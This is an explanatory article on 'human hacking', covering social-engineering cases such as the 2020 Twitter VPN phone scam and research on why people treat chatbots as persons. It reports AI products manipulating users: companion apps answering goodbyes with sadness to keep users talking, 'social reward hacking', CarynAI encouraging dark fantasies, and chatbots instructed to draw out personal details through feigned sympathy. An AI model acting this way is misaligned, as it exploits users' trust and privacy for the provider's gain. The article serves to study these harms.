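# Human hacking: how interactive AI products exploit ordinary psychology to steer their users

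## What human hacking means, and how the idea moved from cybercrime to AI products

Human hacking means getting people to act in someone else's interest by exploiting normal psychological tendencies. The phrase comes from computer security, where it describes how criminals, and the consultants whom companies pay to imitate them, get into a system by manipulating its staff instead of attacking its software. In the 2020s, security researchers also began to apply the idea to conversational AI products whose design or training exploits the way people ordinarily treat one another.

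A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in everyday language, by text or voice. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to produce a plausible next word. Their makers then adjust the models so that people like the replies better. A companion product, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that a company sells, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such products are designed to engage users emotionally, often by taking on an intimate social role, but people also form relationships by accident with chatbots they opened to get work done.

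Human hacking exploits everyday tendencies. People answer questions, return favours, and believe a colleague who seems to know the job. An office would stop functioning if nobody took a colleague's word for anything. These habits serve people well nearly all the time, so falling for a trick that relies on them is not a sign of a weak mind.

### A call from the IT department

The security field calls the criminal version social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information, access or money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity*, define it as exploiting a human vulnerability through social interaction, where a conventional attacker would look for a flaw in the code. They note that a phone call from someone impersonating an insider is sometimes enough.

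That is roughly what happened to Twitter in July 2020. According to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*, which draws on an investigation by New York's financial regulator, the attackers first researched the basic functions and titles of Twitter's employees so that they could pass for colleagues. They then called employees under a pretext, an invented reason for calling. They claimed to be from Twitter's IT department and to be calling about a problem with the VPN, the encrypted connection through which staff reach a company's network from home. Twitter's staff were all working over the VPN and routinely had trouble with it, so an employee may well have been hoping for such a call.

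Rapport, the third step, is the sense of dealing with someone familiar and well disposed. The attackers' research helped create it, since a caller who knows an employee's role and her VPN trouble sounds like a colleague. The caller then asked her to log in on a page that looked identical to the real VPN login but belonged to the attackers. Twitter had a second check that required staff to confirm each login. Cooley (2020) explains in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* that when the attackers entered the stolen passwords on the real site, it sent out confirmation requests, and some of the employees responded to them. In all, four employees gave up their credentials.

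The last step is the exit. If the caller hangs up on good terms, the employee thinks the problem is solved and has no reason to raise the alarm. The Twitter attackers then took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other public figures, posted offers to double any bitcoin that readers sent, and collected more than $118,000.

Criminals still use this method. Google Threat Intelligence Group has tracked one gang that repeatedly breached companies by impersonating IT support on the phone. Google has described another that hires callers to ring employees on their personal mobiles about a "mandatory" security change. In 2026 a hacker took the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the breach relied on a call to a customer support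 agent and a fake login page. The security researcher Troy Hunt remarked that the attack used no AI and called the phishing page "old-school".

### Hadnagy, and the line between influence and manipulation

Christopher Hadnagy, an American security consultant who tests companies by trying to trick their staff, uses the phrase "human hacking" throughout his books. His "fun title" at his own firm is Chief Human Hacker. He told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he developed his method by taking principles from books on his shelf, such as Robert Cialdini's book on influence, and trying them out in phishing emails (messages that lure the reader into clicking a harmful link) and in break-ins that clients had commissioned. He wrote down what he had used and where he had learned it, and the resulting framework came out around 2009.

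Hadnagy's *Social Engineering* followed in December 2010, with the subtitle *The Art of Human Hacking*. The second edition, published in July 2018, changed the subtitle to *The Science of Human Hacking*. The publisher's description said that a company can patch its network but has no software to fall back on when the system is a human being. In 2021, Hadnagy used the phrase as the title of a self-help book for a different audience, *Human Hacking*, with a subtitle about making friends and doing people good along the way. In *Influence and Persuade Through Human Hacking*, the podcast host Brett McKay presented it as the con man's principles put to positive ends.

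Hadnagy, who teaches con men's principles to the public, separates their good use from their bad use by distinguishing influence from manipulation. In 2010 he defined influence as getting another person to want to act or think as one wishes. *Phishing Dark Waters* (Dreeke, Fincher and Hadnagy, 2015) describes manipulation as much the same, except that it typically involves devious intent and almost always serves the manipulator. Security Boulevard (2022) adds that manipulators ignore the other person's good, press for an immediate answer, and use guilt, fear and embarrassment to get it.

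In *Influence vs. Manipulation*, a newsletter from Hadnagy's organisation, Social-Engineer, Eric Maxwell also links manipulation to devious advantage, but he distinguishes it from influence by how the target feels. Manipulation causes stress, anxiety or discomfort, while influence leaves the target content. Maxwell recommends influence because a contented target remains useful. He ends with an example of his own, in which he pretended to work at a man's gym and told the man he had won the last of ten free memberships. Maxwell obtained the man's home address, his birthday and the last four digits of his credit card.

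Maxwell classifies this as influence. It looks like manipulation under the definition in *Phishing Dark Waters*, since the offer was a lie and only the caller gained. The two tests give different answers whenever someone is happy to be exploited, which is the situation critics of companion products worry about. Social-Engineer's *Influencing Others* describes the firm's aim as having clients leave "feeling better for having met us". An app could meet that standard every evening and still do its user more harm than good. Good feeling is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so the judgment has to rest mainly on whose interest the exchange serves.

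### Kindness on a list of vulnerabilities

Security researchers have tried to catalogue what social engineers exploit. Wang and colleagues list 43 human vulnerabilities, which include greed, laziness and gullibility but also helpfulness, sympathy, courtesy, humility, kindness and conscientiousness. "Vulnerability" here has its technical sense, a feature that an attacker can exploit, and many of those listed are qualities nobody would want to lose.

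Wang and colleagues give an example of an attacker exploiting such a virtue. Posing as technical support, he helps a new employee with a network failure, then uses some excuse to ask for her username and password. The researchers attribute her compliance to the norm of reciprocity, the expectation that one returns a favour, and to a newcomer's concern about the impression she makes. In a nastier variant, the attacker causes the network failure himself and waits for the victim to ask him for help.

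Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-Based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology*, drew from 154 papers a list of 41 psychological factors that attackers exploit and 13 techniques for exploiting them. Very little of this psychology began with crime. The factors include the six principles that Cialdini derived from field studies of sales and marketing: people go along with those they like, return favours, copy others, stick to their commitments, defer to authority and overvalue what is scarce.

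These catalogues identify psychological tendencies better than they measure their effects. Longtchi and colleagues found very few experiments that measured how much any factor increases susceptibility, and those had drawbacks, such as a sample of 53 people or one made up of undergraduates. A tendency's inclusion means that attackers target it, but doesn't show how often they succeed. The review also found an imbalance that is relevant to products. Attackers had been using this psychology all along, while the defences, mostly technical filters, drew on just one of the 41 factors.

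### Schneier's definition of a hack

Hadnagy uses the word "hacking" loosely. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, the security technologist Bruce Schneier defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. The hacker follows the rules but defeats their purpose. The system doesn't have to be a computer, and Schneier's longest example is the tax code. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", an arrangement of Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, let companies such as Google and Apple shift profits to low-tax jurisdictions because several countries' laws interacted in a way that none of those countries had planned.

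Schneier argues that the brain is a system of the same kind. It evolved for life in small family groups in the East African highlands about 100,000 years ago, and it relies on shortcuts, quick rules that usually give a good enough answer. For example, people treat a thing with a face as a creature and assume that a thing that talks back has intentions. These rules were safe as long as only animals had faces and only people talked. Anyone who can produce a face or speech without a creature behind it can trigger the response at will. Schneier therefore describes social engineering as a hack of trust and authority much more than of any computer.

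Schneier's definition doesn't fully fit human brains, because a hack is something that a system's designers did not intend, and brains have no designer. At most, one can say that a mental shortcut evolved because it helped the person who had it, and that someone else has now found a use for it. Schneier admits that his definition is subjective, and this weaker version is enough for his argument.

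He then forecast that AI, as it came to mimic people, would "hijack all the mechanisms that humans use to hack each other". He worried about the speed and scale of persuasion by machines, though he didn't think it inherently worse than persuasion by people. An AI system could tailor its approach to each person, as a con artist does, while reaching millions, as an advertiser does. He pictured a robot that looks at its owner with big, sad eyes and asks for a software upgrade. His evidence in 2021 was a mixed collection of laboratory studies and anecdotes, including one experiment in which people followed a faulty robot during a staged emergency. This evidence made the forecast plausible, but little of it was relevant to whether a company could build a business on the effect.

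### From the criminal's tool to the product

Ben Sawyer, a professor at the University of Central Florida, and Matthew Canham, now head of the Cognitive Security Institute, took a similar argument to the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In their abstract, Black Hat's *Me and My Evil Digital Twin* (2023), they predicted that people would perceive language models as sentient long before any machine was conscious. They also claimed, according to SC Media's report on the talk, *AI 'evil twins' may already be manipulating human nature* (2023), that AI can get people to act against their own interests even when they know they are talking to a machine.

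Two years later, Sawyer and Canham (2025) titled a slide in *Evil Digital Twin, Too* "The Attack Surface is Between your Ears". An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get in. Their main example was CarynAI, a digital copy of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that the company Forever Voices launched in May 2023 at a dollar a minute. It reportedly earned $70,000 in its first week. It also began to encourage users' dark fantasies, and it was no longer available by October.

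Conference slides are weak evidence, and the two speakers conflated two different things. The abstract of the second talk, Black Hat's *Evil Digital Twin, Too* (2025), is largely about attackers who use language models to do social engineering at low cost. Those attackers are criminals committing fraud with a better tool. CarynAI's customers, by contrast, knew they were paying for a copy, and the money went to the company that ran the service.

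Products worked against their own customers long before chatbots existed. A dark pattern, or deceptive pattern, is a design choice that leads users to act against their own interests and in the provider's. For example, a countdown timer that hurries a purchase exploits the known tendency to want scarce things, and an extra that a web shop has already added to the basket exploits the tendency to leave defaults alone.

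Chatbots widen the range of dark patterns. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* describes a taxonomy by Ruchika Joshi, Adinawa Adjagbodjou and Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who looked at general chatbots and companions and sorted the possible dark patterns into 37 kinds. Some exploit the desire for connection. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes patterns that exploit the unspoken norms of personal relationships as perhaps the most potent. The consumer group Public Citizen argues that businesses are fully aware that human-like design sways consumers. This is an advocate's claim about what companies know, and it needs different evidence from a claim about what their products do.

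### Four parts of a hack

The fake technician and the companion app can be compared by asking four questions about each: what the tendency is, what cue triggers it, what the person then does, and who gains. The first two correspond roughly to the factors and techniques of Longtchi and colleagues. The other two come from the definition of human hacking, because the cue must change what the person does, and it is hard to call that change exploitation unless someone else gains from it.

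For the app, the table covers the use of emotion to keep a user from ending the relationship, a tactic that *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) discusses.

| | Con artist posing as technical support | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Returning a favour | Not wanting to hurt someone by leaving |
| Cue | He fixes a fault, perhaps one he caused | It answers a goodbye with words of sadness |
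| Behaviour | The employee tells him her password | The user stays and goes on talking |
| Who gains | The con artist, at the employee's and her firm's expense | The provider, if longer use brings in money; the user may gain or lose |

Each row is a separate claim. A psychology experiment can establish that people dislike hurting others by leaving, and reading the app's messages can establish that they exploit this. Finding out whether the sad reply keeps users talking requires comparing users who receive it with users who do not. Whether the provider profits depends on how it earns its money. It is easy to assume the other rows are true when there is good evidence for the first two.

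Most steps in the Twitter call have a counterpart in the app. Users supply the research by telling the app about their lives. The app's persona serves as the pretext, supportive language builds rapport, and the request may be for a subscription or just more conversation. The exit has no counterpart, because a company that sells subscriptions wants users to come back, whereas a thief wants to hang up before the employee starts to think. The company therefore has a reason, which the thief lacks, to keep its users reasonably satisfied.

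### Where the comparison strains

Nobody at Twitter asked for the call, whereas people who use companion apps seek them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents a survey of 404 regular users in which fun and curiosity were the top reasons for using them, ahead of passing the time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. It is awkward to call people victims of something they looked for and enjoy, but choosing an app does not mean agreeing to each of its cues.

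The Twitter attack also depended on a false belief, and would have failed if the employees had known who was calling. People who use AI companions already know they are talking to software. Schneier, like Sawyer and Canham, holds that knowing this does not stop the response. He writes that people will protect a toy dinosaur from harm even though they can see it is green plastic. If they are right, deception matters less with companions than in a con, and a label reading "this is an AI" will protect users less than the caller's real name would have protected the Twitter employees.

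Unlike the Twitter employees, who clearly did not benefit, the user of an AI product may. Some of the studies summarised in the safety report link heavy use of AI companions to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or that they have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. An app that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it may both comfort her and bring her back to a paid service.

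Finally, the effect may be unintended. A con artist has a plan, whereas a chatbot's clinging reply may be a by-product of training, one form of what *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* calls social reward hacking. Schneier's Belfer Center essay first says that his scenarios require no evil intent, but later insists that people will design and pay for all of these systems in order to manipulate others for a purpose. CarynAI is an intermediate case. Forever Voices charged by the minute, so it had good reason to want long conversations, but Marjorie, whose likeness it was selling, said the chatbot had gone rogue. A company in that position did not plan its product's effect on people, but it may notice the effect, profit from it and leave it alone. The comparison with a con artist does not settle what to call that conduct.

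## Why people respond to a chatbot as if it were a person

A companion app's sad reply to a goodbye can only work on someone who responds to the app as though it had feelings to hurt. The other tendencies that a chatbot can exploit, such as returning favours and confiding, also largely depend on people treating it as a person. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. People responded this way to the first program that could keep up one side of a typed conversation, long before anyone had a commercial reason to encourage it.

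### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It had no representation of what a sentence meant. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence into pieces around it, and reassembled the pieces by a fixed rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", it dropped the opening, replaced "you" with "I" and "me" with "you", and added a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a generic remark or reused material from earlier in the conversation.

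ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same kind of assumption about the program, and so supplied most of its apparent intelligence themselves. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker and helps her keep feeling heard and understood.

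*Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), by David Berry of the Eliza Archaeology project, collects the different accounts Weizenbaum gave of his secretary, who became the famous case. She had watched him work on the program for months and, he wrote in 1967, "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was describing the effect of short exposures to the program as "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

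A request for privacy is weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone typing about her private life may well want her boss out of the room, whatever she believes about the machine. Berry adds that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of ELIZA's published transcript, and that drafts in the archive show somebody tidied the transcript before publication. The program's behavior is better documented. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports getting the original code running again after some sixty years. With the 1966 rules, the program followed the published dialogue except in two places.

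Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a tool for studying how people make sense of a machine's output and never meant to build a chatbot. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposed experiments, which he never ran, on what people come to believe about a program they know is a program. It also mentioned that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Shrager attributes this illusion to interpretation rather than a mental malfunction. Interpretation is the normal process by which people find meaning in whatever they hear or read, and nobody can hold a conversation without it.

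### Are people polite to computers?

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other, a claim known as "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate it with the example of an author who calls to ask how you liked his book. You will probably tell him it was fine, but you may be less positive if a stranger asks.

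A 1994 experiment by Nass and his colleagues recreated this situation with a computer in the author's place. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told every student that the same eight answers were right, and displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". The students then rated the sessions on a list of adjectives that included "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". One group gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and another group used an identical computer in a different room.

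Students who filled in the questionnaire on the teaching computer gave that computer an average of 5.6 out of 10, and those who answered elsewhere gave it 4.5. The choice of machine should have made no difference if they had regarded the computer purely as equipment. The researchers had kept it as impersonal as they could. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never used the student's name. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) went on to report, from an experiment with 48 people, that a minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer a "personality", and that people responded to it much as they would to a similar human personality.

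The politeness result came from groups of ten students, though, and it has not held up. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty. In the early 1990s even experienced users mostly typed documents and email, so a machine that taught and praised was strange to them, and the effect wore off as such machines became ordinary. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, so participants were being polite in both rooms. Both groups' scores were close to those of the polite group in 1994, which fits this second explanation, but students thirty years apart are hard to compare.

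The failed replication matters less for chatbots than it might seem, because the experiment deliberately left out almost everything that makes a chatbot seem human. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* likewise expects the social response to persist with language models, which are still new and give richer cues than a desktop computer did. That expectation needs evidence from chatbots themselves. Heyselaar's result does undermine Reeves and Nass's strong claim that everybody responds socially to media, automatically and regardless of experience.

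### Habit, vigilance and the wish for company

Reeves and Nass explained the response as an automatic habit. Much like Schneier on mental shortcuts, they argued that people evolved quick reactions to talk and praise when only other people produced them. On this account, people react politely to a computer even if they don't believe it has feelings, and Nass's participants insisted afterwards that they had not been polite. The theory explains why such bare cues could have an effect, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect should vanish within thirty years.

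Another theory is that humans are over-sensitive detectors of agents, meaning beings that act with intentions. A person who hears a rustle in the grass loses very little by wrongly assuming it is a lion but may die by wrongly assuming it is the wind, so evolution would have favoured people who sense a mind too readily. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to chatbots, and *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* even applies it to ethicists who worry about the moral status of AI.

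*I see moving people* notes that the theory has drawn significant criticism in the study of religion, where it originated, and that there is little empirical support for the proposed link between false detections and belief in the supernatural. An experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe also suggests that people don't simply detect a being at the slightest cue. Researchers sent people through an empty virtual forest after telling them that the chance of meeting another being was either 5% or 95%. Mist made people "see" more beings, but what they had been told to expect mattered most. A chatbot also differs from an ambiguous cue such as a rustle, because its user is reading clear sentences.

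Other work cited by Reinecke and colleagues applies more directly to chatbots. An experimenter talked to a box covered in brown fur, and the box beeped back in turn, with beeps that varied roughly as speech does. Babies of 12 to 13 months who had watched this followed the box's "gaze" when it turned, which babies don't do with ordinary objects. Taking turns in a conversation was apparently enough for them to treat the box as they would a person.

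The third possible explanation is motivation. *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to explain and predict what something will do, and when they want company. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested the effect of wanting to explain in five studies and found that people attributed more of a mind to things whose behaviour seemed unpredictable. This may well apply to chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question.

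The evidence that people anthropomorphise more when they lack company is less consistent. Among 217 adults in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier people currently anthropomorphised somewhat more. But people with more social ties also reported anthropomorphising more, particularly as children, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. These are correlations, so they can't show that loneliness causes people to anthropomorphise.

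The three explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on who is susceptible. If the response is an automatic habit, nearly everyone would respond to a chatbot's cues. If it comes from a wish for company, the cues would work best on lonely people, including the customers of products sold to them. There is better evidence that people in general respond to conversation this way than that lonely people are especially susceptible.

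### The cues, and who sets them

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers often use one word for both human-likeness, which a designer builds in, and anthropomorphism, which the user does. A robot that backs away from someone may seem frightened to one observer and polite to another. The designer chooses the movement but has only partial control over how people interpret it.

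Control over a chatbot's cues is divided. The interface designer decides what appears on the screen or comes out of the speaker. The company that runs the product also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Training gives the model its default manner, which it keeps unless a prompt changes it. A small firm that builds a companion app on another company's model controls the interface and the prompt but has little control over the model's training.

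| Cue | Example | Who mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| First-person feelings | "I love talking about this" | Training sets the default; the system prompt can strengthen or suppress it |
| Claimed life history | A story about a childhood holiday | The system prompt, when it gives the model a character to play |
| Sympathy and approval | "That sounds exhausting" | Training, with adjustment by the system prompt |
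| Voice | Spoken replies with pauses and a laugh | The interface designer picks the voice; training shapes the delivery |
| Typing delay | Moving dots before a reply | The interface designer |
| Memory | A question about last week's job interview | The interface designer, whose software stores details and feeds them back to the model |
| Name and face | "Alex", next to a portrait | The interface designer, or the user where the app allows it |

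When a chatbot's humanlike behavior causes problems, how easily a company can fix it depends on where the behavior comes from. The company can remove a typing delay in an afternoon, but the chatbot's habit of saying it has feelings may come from the training of a model that someone else owns.

### Measuring human-like behaviour over several turns

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured the cues in a model's words. They listed 14 behaviours in four groups. Claims to personhood cover sentience, a personal history, personal relationships and the use of "I". Claims to inner states cover desires, emotions and agency. Claims to a body cover physical form, movement and the senses. Relationship-building covers empathy, validation (affirming the user's feelings and opinions), relatability and explicit references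 to a friendship or romance with the user.

The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight situations, such as planning a trip or coping with burnout, which gave 960 openings. A language model played the user and used each opening to start a five-turn conversation with each of four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also being tested, then judged every reply for 13 of the behaviours by majority vote. A simple count measured the use of "I" and similar words.

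The four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building behaviors were the most frequent, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the companies' similar training methods discourage models from mentioning a childhood or a family but encourage friendliness. The discouragement doesn't always work. In one sample conversation, a user who felt anxious at parties asked how the model coped, and it replied that it takes deep breaths and steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming.

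Human-like behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first occurrences came after the opening reply, so a safety test that covers only a model's first answer would miss them. A reply with human-like behaviour was also more likely to be followed by another. This could be because the model builds on its own earlier words, or because some topics, such as loneliness, invite such replies at every turn.

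These frequencies do not describe everyday use, because the opening questions, such as what the model most enjoyed doing as a child, were designed to draw the behaviour out. Some categories are also vague. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with each other 87% of the time about claims to a personal history but only 56% of the time about empathy, so the count of "empathetic" replies depends heavily on the rater.

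Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether the behaviours affect real users. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version's system prompt called for many human-like behaviours, and the other's called for few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people gave the first version an average of 4 and the second 3.25. They also used somewhat more human terms to describe the first version in their own words. Because people were assigned to a version at random, the difference in behaviour must have caused the difference in perception. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the experiment also shows how much a company can change with the system prompt alone.

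### Why knowing it is a machine does not stop the response

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues at Google Research asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 68% of participants called the chatbot somewhat or completely human-like, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious.

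A program that chats fluently about cooking does write like a person, and a user can say so without being mistaken about what it is. The more alarming figure, for consciousness, may partly reflect the questionnaire. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More common answers were the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (22%).

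Knowing that a chatbot is software is separate from making sense of what it writes. To answer "How did the interview go?", a person has to read the words as if someone wanted to know. Knowing that software produced them doesn't provide another way to read them. The emotional reaction comes with the reading, just as a filmgoer flinches despite knowing that the people on screen are actors. This would explain the behavior of Weizenbaum's secretary without assuming she was deluded. It also agrees with Reeves and Nass's view that belief is automatic and doubt comes later.

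Knowing that the other party is a machine does weaken the response, however. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or engage an interviewer presented as human than a computer interviewer. In *One size fits all?*, which adapted a test of everyday considerateness for use with robots, participants treated the robots less considerately than people treat each other. In the virtual forest, too, what people had been led to expect strongly affected what they saw. So users treat a chatbot enough like a person for its cues to have some effect, though not exactly like one. The size of the effect depends on the behaviour in question.

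### More human-like, but no more trusted

Critics and companies often assume that a more human-like chatbot will be both more engaging and more trusted. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied two sets of human-like cues. The presentation cues were a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal writing, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociability cues were warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and a manner that adapted to the user's. Each participant got a chatbot with both sets, one set or neither.

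Each bundle alone raised the rating of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together by about 0.4. People who got both also sent more messages than people who got neither, by a quarter of a standard deviation. That difference is small for one person but would interest a company with millions of users. The chatbot also wrote more in the human-like versions, though nobody had instructed it to, and its longer replies may have drawn out longer answers.

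Making the chatbot more human-like did not change how much people trusted it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a game played for real rewards, in which each person decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People entrusted practically identical amounts to the most and least human-like versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a fairly small difference. The researchers suggest this is likely because human-like cues, such as a name and a warm manner, did not change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was.

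This seems to conflict with earlier findings. Reinecke and colleagues cite research in which users who saw Amazon's Alexa as human-like also trusted it more, and similar results for a simulated chatbot. But people who already like and trust an assistant may describe it in human terms for that reason. Experiments in which researchers add human-like cues and trust doesn't change are better evidence of what the cues do.

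The effects also varied by country, which the averages don't show. In Brazil, the human-like versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but little warmth reduced all three. Even the rise in perceived human-likeness was statistically clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences need further study and don't support general claims about Brazilian or Japanese character. They are still a reason not to assume that results from American users hold everywhere.

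The experiment provides little evidence about the situations that worry critics most. Participants had one typed conversation about harmless subjects, with little at stake. A lonely user who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for a year is in a different position, as is someone asking about a lump in her breast.

Human-like design also has advantages. Three quarters of the participants in the ten-country study wanted a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. Phillips and de Visser cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which anthropomorphism benefited people's dealings with robots, though the size of the benefit varied considerably by task. In education, Reinecke and colleagues describe experiments in which pupils remembered more and felt more motivated when illustrations had human features, such as blood platelets with arms and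 legs. The most human-like pictures worked no better than the least human-like ones, and the experiments did not involve chatbots, but they do suggest that a designer can have an honest reason to give a product human features.

### Which cues have causal evidence behind them

The best-supported cue is conversation itself. The furry box gave the babies no other cue, and ELIZA had little more than typed words and a therapist's manner. Companies can't remove this cue from a chatbot, because a chatbot has to converse.

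Two large experiments give causal evidence that combinations of cues affect how people respond to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that human-like wording makes a model seem more human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested two bundles of cues and found that either one has this effect, and that both together make people write more. Neither experiment isolated the effects of individual cues, so the name Alex, the emoji, the professed feelings and the invented childhood may each have mattered a great deal or not at all.

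Designers may add typing delays to chatbots on a hunch. A pause might make a chatbot seem thoughtful, or merely slow. Many people mentioned response speed when they explained their impressions, but the researchers counted praise for quick replies together with complaints about slow ones. The experiment that varied speed also changed the name, tone and emoji, so it can't isolate the effect of speed.

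Reinecke and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more when the cars have a voice, a name and a gender. These features were again combined, so the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of voice, and it concerns cars rather than chatbots. Both of the large chatbot experiments used only text, and neither varied whether the chatbot remembered the user from an earlier conversation, although memory is central to what companion products sell. The experiments therefore don't show how much a familiar voice or a remembered detail adds to the effect of the words.

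## How chatbots draw out personal information and steer spending

Social engineers mostly want information or money, and a company that runs a chatbot can profit from both. Users reveal information in their questions, and many ask the chatbot what to buy. Researchers have begun to measure how much more people reveal, and how their spending changes, when a chatbot is designed to draw out information or steer purchases.

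### Returning a confidence

When an acquaintance mentions a painful divorce, the listener often feels she should share something private in return. The reciprocity norm applies to confidences as it does to favours. Two people who exchange confidences also gain some protection, because each now knows something that could embarrass the other, but a chatbot "risks nothing in the exchange" (*AI and My Values*, 2026).

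Youngme Moon's "Intimate Exchanges" (2000) tested whether people respond to a computer's disclosures with their own. A computer asked people personal questions by text, and with some of them it first disclosed something about itself. For instance, it told them that its users rarely needed its full speed, then asked about their own disappointments. These people gave more intimate answers than those it questioned without disclosing anything. Nass's politeness result, from the same line of research, later failed to replicate, so Moon's finding is a good reason to test chatbots but not a substitute for testing them.

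In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this kind with 502 people. They gave chatbots four sets of instructions and randomly assigned each participant to one chatbot. The benign version just chatted. The direct version asked openly for personal details at every turn, and the "user-benefit" version answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal version also answered and asked, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they could talk about whatever they liked. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation.

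The direct and user-benefit versions drew out the most personal information, in about equal amounts. The reciprocal version drew out less than either, but far more than the benign one, which drew out almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues still consider reciprocity clearly the most effective strategy, because users of the direct and user-benefit versions said the chatbot wanted too much information and often asked irrelevant questions. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs was asked for a name and age. Another felt "interrogated". Users expressed discomfort in a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version. None expressed discomfort with the reciprocal version, and its users trusted it about as much as others trusted the benign one.

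Users who noticed the questioning also lied to protect themselves. The researchers could confirm that 40 people had given false details, of whom 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit versions and only four to the reciprocal one. The raw counts therefore overstate how much accurate information blunt questioning obtains. Nobody knows by how much, because the researchers could check only basic facts such as age and country, and only for a sample of participants.

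The trial is weaker evidence about reciprocity itself because, unlike Moon's computer, the chatbot shared nothing about itself, only stories about other people. A few participants found the stories "inauthentic", while none objected to the supportive tone. The sympathy or the promise of confidentiality may explain most of the effect.

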